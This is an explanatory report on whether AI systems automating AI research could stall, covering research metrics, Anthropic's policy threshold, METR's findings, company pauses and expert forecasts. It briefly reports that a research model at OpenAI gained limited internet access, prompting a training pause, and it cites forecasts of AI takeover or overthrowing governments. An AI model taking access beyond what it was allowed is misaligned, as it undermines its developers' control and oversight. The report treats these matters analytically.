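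Companies could learn a good deal from their own records as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics, of which several would help here:

- Controlled comparisons of people working alone, AI working alone, and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI alone does best, people are no longer adding anything on those tasks.
- How researchers spend their time, recorded by software that sorts the activity on their screens. A shift from writing code to checking AI's work would show where people still hold things up.
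- How a company divides its compute, especially between AI agents doing internal research and models serving customers.
- The capital share, which is compute costs as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. The share tends to rise as AI replaces staff, but it also rises when training runs get bigger or chips get more expensive.
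- How much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed score. This can hide a plateau, because reaching 50% on a test may get cheaper every year while the best model stays stuck at 75%.

Hiring more researchers wouldn't prove that AI can't do their work. Until automation is complete, AI can make the remaining human work more valuable, so companies may hire more people right up to that point.

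*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, holds back the pace. Measurements would then show high automation and little acceleration, as they would in a stall. If AI later learned that task, progress could speed up dramatically with little change in the measured share of automated work. A flat pace is therefore weak evidence of a lasting stall if only one or two human tasks remain and AI is getting better at them.

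Outsiders can't collect most of these data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them in a standard form to officials and independent auditors. The reports would cover how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs limit progress, what share of research contributions AI makes, and how fast efficiency improves. They would also show how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI workers. This spending breakdown would do much to settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

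They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its internal risk teams have.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of staff productivity and AI use. OpenAI's include the speed of experiments and how often people had to step in, sorted by the length of the task. That last measure could be especially useful, because if poor judgement caused a stall, the rate of intervention on long tasks should stop falling. But neither company has said at what level of these measures it would limit its research.

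### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the overall pace of AI progress: twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, where the doubling is plausibly due to AI. The company also meets the threshold if it only expects to reach that pace. A version of the policy from early 2026 instead set the threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Progress appears to have sped up around the start of 2024, so the newer threshold is probably higher.

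In August the company said it had not reached a doubling, but Benzinga (2026) reported that it was less confident of this than before because its models were beginning to reach the top of its most concrete tests. By November the company said it might cross the threshold soon, while Cotra thought it already had. According to Brinsa, METR thinks "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

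The dispute is partly about which capabilities count. The policy refers to overall capabilities, but METR's central finding covers only well-specified tasks. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, the overall pace may not have doubled. The dispute is also about how much of any speedup AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. If Tadepalli is right that the share is below half, the figure would be less than 1.5 times. The policy's test is only whether AI is "plausibly" the cause, which can be interpreted broadly.

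Measuring how much AI helps each researcher would not settle the question either, because estimates differ widely on how much help it takes to double the overall pace. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa guessed that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed 5 times, Cotra about 10, and Anthropic about 40. In Anthropic's October polls, staff reported being 12 times as productive on average, which would be enough under three of these four estimates, though they probably overestimate their own gains.

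Anthropic is probably close to the threshold, but estimates of its speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which is too wide to say which side it is on. Whether progress keeps accelerating matters more for the question of a stall, because a company can cross the threshold and then go no faster. Suppose an assessment in late 2027 again finds progress at twice the old pace, although AI helps each researcher twice as much as it did in 2026. The extra labour would then have gone into keeping up with harder problems, and the feedback loop would look weak. If the assessment instead found four times the old pace, with no faster growth in training or research compute, a stall would seem much less likely.

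### What could be mistaken for a stall

Research might seem to slow down because outsiders can see less of it. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on that information. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But if a later assessment found a slower pace and Anthropic again redacted most of the evidence, readers could not check whether the research itself had slowed.

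Companies may also leave out weak results to protect their reputation or, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out, understate automation for fear of government intervention. Repeating the same assessment each year under the same redaction rules would let readers compare the conclusions even without the evidence. Governments could collect the figures in confidence and publish totals for the industry. Public discoveries provide another check, because they should eventually speed up too if a company's private research is speeding up sharply. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate.

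**A change in compute growth.** Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown because other companies use much of that supply. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to hold a much larger share within a few years. Their compute growth would then depend more closely on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production would take dramatic economic changes.

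Progress would then probably slow, at least at first. To tell whether the loop had stalled, an observer would have to remove the effect of compute, as in the example with effective compute. If software progress kept accelerating, the loop would still be compounding, but if it slowed when fewer chips were added, then progress had depended on those chips and the loop would have stalled. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a large purchase of new chips can hide a stall for a year or two.

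Benchmark scores may stop rising only because models have reached the top of the test. Harder tests can show whether models are still improving, as long as the testers know that skilled people can do the tasks. If the newest models beat older ones by a wide margin on the harder test, the old test was too easy to measure the improvement. If they score no better than the older ones and still well below the maximum, models have probably stopped improving at that kind of work. Testers can also record how much time and money each model needs to complete the old tasks, since those can keep falling after the scores stop rising.

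OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend).

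Pauses this short can distort a trend measured over a short period. Suppose a company is improving at twice its old pace and then makes no progress for six weeks. Its measured pace would be about 1.5 times the old one over half a year, and about 1.8 times over a full year. The real effect at Anthropic should be smaller, because research at smaller scales continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

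A pause has known dates, and the company's records should show that it stopped certain training runs or moved their chips to other work. In a true stall, the chips stay in use but the results get worse. Once training resumes after a pause, progress should return to at least its earlier pace, perhaps with a jump as the company uses ideas its researchers tested during the pause. If progress stays slow for several months after that, the pause is no longer a good explanation.

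A chart of public models could flatten only because companies are holding back releases, even if their research is still advancing. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and OpenAI shelved a model planned for October. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. That gap would grow if AI-driven research were compounding, but it also grows whenever a company finishes a model and doesn't release it. Only scores for internal models, dated from when staff first used them, can distinguish these two causes.

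As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. This restriction could help show whether better models supply much more research labour. If they do, the company's researchers should get noticeably more done after each wait than during it. Two weeks is short and research output is noisy, so it would take several models to see a pattern.

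If the pauses became long or permanent, AI research would have stalled in practice. But that would not show whether the loop could have sustained itself, and the question would matter again as soon as anyone resumed the work.

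## How likely do forecasters think a stall is, and why?

Few people have estimated the chance that AI research will stall, so readers have to infer it from forecasts of other events. In 2025, ten people with excellent records at predicting world events gave a median estimate of 8% for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. In November 2026, a team of AI forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass the best human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

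The probability of a stall is not simply 100% minus the probability that AI progress triples in speed by 2029. If progress does not triple in speed by then, the feedback loop of AI improving AI research may have faded, or the acceleration may just be a year late. A tripling would not rule out a stall either, because automating research could speed up progress once before good ideas ran short.

### What the surveys asked

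In 2025, METR ran a pilot survey of eight AI experts and ten superforecasters with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Superforecasters earn the title through accurate predictions, mostly about world affairs, and don't need to know much about AI.

Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. An explosion that began in 2029 or steady progress at two and a half times the 2018–2024 rate would both count as a "no".

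A "yes" would not require a self-sustaining loop either. Progress seems to have sped up around the start of 2024. If it was then running at 1.5 times its 2018 to 2024 average, the doubling that METR has since found at Anthropic would bring it to three times that average. Two years at that speed would be enough for a "yes". The comparison is rough because METR measured a capability index at one company over one year.

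The conditional forecasts bear more directly on a stall. Participants also imagined that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median probability that progress would triple in speed by the deadline barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. So both groups still thought a tripling unlikely, even with AI that good. When participants instead imagined a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

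These numbers are fragile because one or two of the eight experts could move the median a long way, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters every month. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it looked for signs of AI-driven acceleration, and it reported the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. The median expert gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50%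 chance by the end of 2032. These answers suggest that few on the panel expected an explosion in AI progress within two years, but they don't show whether the experts thought the loop of AI improving AI would eventually fade.

### Forecasts since METR's assessment

Several forecasters changed their forecasts after METR concluded that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

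The forecast is weaker evidence against a stall than it seems. One of the team's methods extends the recent rate of progress, with no further speed-up from automation, and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Full automation could therefore arrive soon even if AI-driven research never accelerates again. Davidson thinks what happens after that "could still go either way".

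Another method gives an even earlier date. The team kept only the simulations from its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which is how it interpreted METR's result. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The team therefore relied on a few unusual runs from a model that had just made a bad prediction, and it could not establish why the prediction was bad.

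Other forecasters gave their numbers in interviews and posts. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, spoke as a private citizen in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) quotes at length from a statement published by Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that timelines should shorten but worried that some people were overreacting.

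| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | About 1 in 3 |
| Shlegeris | AI much smarter than humans in every way | Within a year | About 1 in 3 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody slows down | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
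| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Erdil is the most sceptical forecaster in the table, but his answer implies less than an 80% chance of a stall. His median date for full automation is 2040, so much of that 80% covers slower progress that continues for many years, possibly ending in an explosion.

Christiano and the AI Futures Project also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI-driven AI research. If governments or companies do, it may stall without proving either forecast wrong. If such a slowdown is fairly likely, a stall is more likely than these forecasts suggest.

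Forecasts of disaster are even less informative about the chance of a stall. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. The other 90% includes both a stall and every outcome in which AI becomes superintelligent without taking over.

### Cotra's extrapolation

A short calculation by Cotra strongly influenced the November debate. It implies superintelligence within a year, though she calls it naive. Häggström quotes it in full.

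Cotra estimates that it took about a year's worth of progress to get from a modest speed-up to AI doubling the pace of research. If each further doubling takes the same amount of progress, the next will take only six months, because research now moves twice as fast. The one after that will take three months, and the one after that six weeks. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … approaches 12 months, at which point the pace would be infinite. Cotra expects software to reach a ceiling before then, but thinks the ceiling is very far above today's models.

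The result rests on the assumption that each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If ideas get harder to find or chips run short, each doubling may take more progress than the last. The table keeps Cotra's first six months and varies this assumption:

| Progress needed for each doubling, compared with the last | From 2 to 4 times the old pace | From 4 to 8 times | From 8 to 16 times | When the pace becomes infinite |
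|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | After 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | After 24 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 3 times as much | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | Never |

The first row matches the growth model with r, the returns to research effort, fixed above 1. In both, each doubling of the growth rate requires the same proportional gain in software efficiency. The calculation therefore assumes that the loop already sustains itself, which is what sceptics dispute.

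However, to argue for a stall, sceptics need to show that the doublings will stop, not just that each will be harder than the last. Even in the bottom row, research reaches 16 times its old pace in about two and a half years.

METR has found only one doubling so far, and it takes at least two to tell whether they are arriving faster. The size of the first step is also uncertain. Davidson notes that Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress while the supply of research labour was growing quickly. If each doubling takes two years' worth of progress instead of one, the steps last 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of two years. The later steps would also be shorter than a large training run.

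Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, considers superhuman AI by 2027 plausible if the pace keeps doubling. A one-time doubling would mean the loop had stalled, but Linch still thinks reasonable extrapolations lead to superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

### Trends that have not bent

Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely, though they do not give a probability. Their reason, in Anthropic's June essay, is that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, and "We have not yet seen that curve bend." That reason still held in November, when Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

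This is good evidence against a plateau in the next few months but weaker evidence about the years after that, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until shortly before it flattens. A standard S-curve that starts out doubling every 3.6 months is still doubling about every 4 months when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and it passes half its ceiling less than a year later. Researchers could easily miss the difference between 3.6 and 4 months because the measurements are imprecise. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

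The point about S-curves doesn't show when progress will plateau, though. It is a reason to be uncertain about 2028, but hardly a reason to expect a plateau in 2027. It would have applied equally well in 2023, and anyone who predicted a plateau then on these grounds was wrong.

Trends could also stay steady if the pace of progress depended on inputs such as chips, so Favaro and Clark's evidence has much less bearing on whether progress could continue without more chips.

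### Who has been right so far?

People who expected slow progress have mostly done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months would have been quite accurate as predictions for the next 6 to 18 months. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 8% less weight than the experts' 20%.

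The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The number of problems solved by at least one model had therefore risen by only two, a smaller gain than the jump in the best score suggests.

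Cotra came third among more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, however, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and she guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by December.

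In November METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Her January forecast now looks nearly right, and the March revision looks much too high. But METR used new, harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and unreleased models may do better. Still, this forecast is no longer a clear case of AI beating expectations, though people cite it as one.

Some predictions of fast progress also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. Progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised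 to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and were somewhat more confident in them. The large revision came in November. The team deserves credit for publishing its mistakes, but individual forecasts should not carry great weight when they change this much.

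Most of these forecasts were about capabilities, at a time when companies were adding chips very quickly. Forecasters can underestimate how fast models improve without underestimating how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's 4% forecast is more relevant because it was about that speed-up. If METR is right about Anthropic, the forecast was far too low.

### Does the speed-up so far rule out a stall?

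In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that METR's finding should have changed forecasts as much as it did. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them.

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up. But in a model by Greenblatt, even a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree to either trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

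Asking about trades is a good way to stop people naming impressive multiples. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for research, so the answer leaves out what researchers had already gained from AI. The respondents also worked at OpenAI, where AI may help less than it does at Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3, though not by much.

Faster growth in compute for experiments could explain part of the rest. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast in Greenblatt's model, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models in 2026 even though its research seemed much less automated than Anthropic's. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Google may still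 be behind on unreleased models, so this argument is suggestive at best.

None of this shows that the loop will stall, only that it may be further from sustaining itself than METR's finding suggests.

Forecasters who think a stall is unlikely also expect companies to work around the limits, for example by running smaller experiments and having AI review code. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Davidson notes that METR was not confident of this and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

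Such workarounds often help only once. Davidson thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. If he is right, research could double in speed once or twice more before reaching that limit. After those doublings, people would reasonably conclude that the sceptics were wrong, even though the limit was close.

Forecasters also disagree about what automated AI research would lead to. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field as one more research problem. Tadepalli replies that people who expect slow progress usually reject this assumption, because other fields may need data that takes time to collect, and METR's report doesn't address it.

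Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, mainly because AI has advanced so quickly in fields where answers are easy to check, and he thinks this progress will extend to AI research (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing like this. Patel replied that he too had long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). AI research may need those abilities less than most jobs do, but the rejected papers in the Kirgis study are a reason to doubt that it is similar enough to mathematics for AI to advance as quickly there.

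### Interests and shared evidence

Many of these forecasters have something to gain from their forecasts. AI companies need investors, who may pay more for a technology if they think it will soon improve itself. Groups that want a pause get more attention if the danger looks close. But some forecasters speak against their own side's interests. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said AI companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now".

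Selection may affect survey results more than dishonesty does. People who expect an explosion have good reason to join an AI company or study the subject, so a survey of specialists will contain many of them. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers for interviews, and 25 agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, eight through related workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A random sample of AI researchers would probably have worried less, although Field and colleagues also sought critics.

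This may also explain why the academics interviewed were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies. The company researchers might know more, since they see unreleased models, or they might have joined because they already believed in rapid progress. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

The November forecasts are also much less independent than their number suggests. All of them followed the same METR report, from which Anthropic had removed most of the strongest evidence. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, for comments on her post. Shlegeris referred readers to Cotra's post for the reasoning behind his number. The AI Futures Project used a simple model by Davidson as one of its methods. If METR overestimated the role of AI, most of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

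Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people revised their views so strongly in one direction. A report that Anthropic had doubled its pace was a reason to expect faster progress. But a careful forecaster should also have counted Google's report, a month earlier, that it had found no significant speed-up as a reason to expect slower progress.

### Facts and base rates

In the 2025 pilot, the experts' median probability for a threefold speed-up was at first 12 percentage points above the superforecasters'. The gap shrank to 2.5 points when both groups imagined that AI had beaten people at month-long research projects. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how good AI would become at research, which tests can settle.

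The two groups still disagreed widely about the effects of such a speed-up. The survey also covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was always below 0.5%. The gap did not close even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events, as they usually have in the past.

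More evidence could help settle several of the disputes about a stall. Anthropic could publish how fast its compute for experiments has grown. Researchers could test whether results from small models hold for large ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubted in 2025 that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. But he said in Asterisk that he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell.

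The other disputes are about base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Almost every technology has improved more slowly as the easy gains ran out, and none has had runaway growth, not even computer chips. Naam's case for a weak loop relies heavily on this kind of history. Forecasters on the other side reply that no earlier technology could take over the work of its own researchers, so the history may not apply. They prefer to start from the recent record, in which people who expected AI to slow down were usually wrong. Both starting points are reasonable, and no measurement of Anthropic's research can show which is right.

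A forecaster's starting estimate can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a new finding is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. Someone who started at 20%, like Erdil, should move to 50%. Someone who started at 1%, because runaway growth in a technology is so rare, should move only to about 4%. The second person would need four separate findings of that strength in total to get above 50%.
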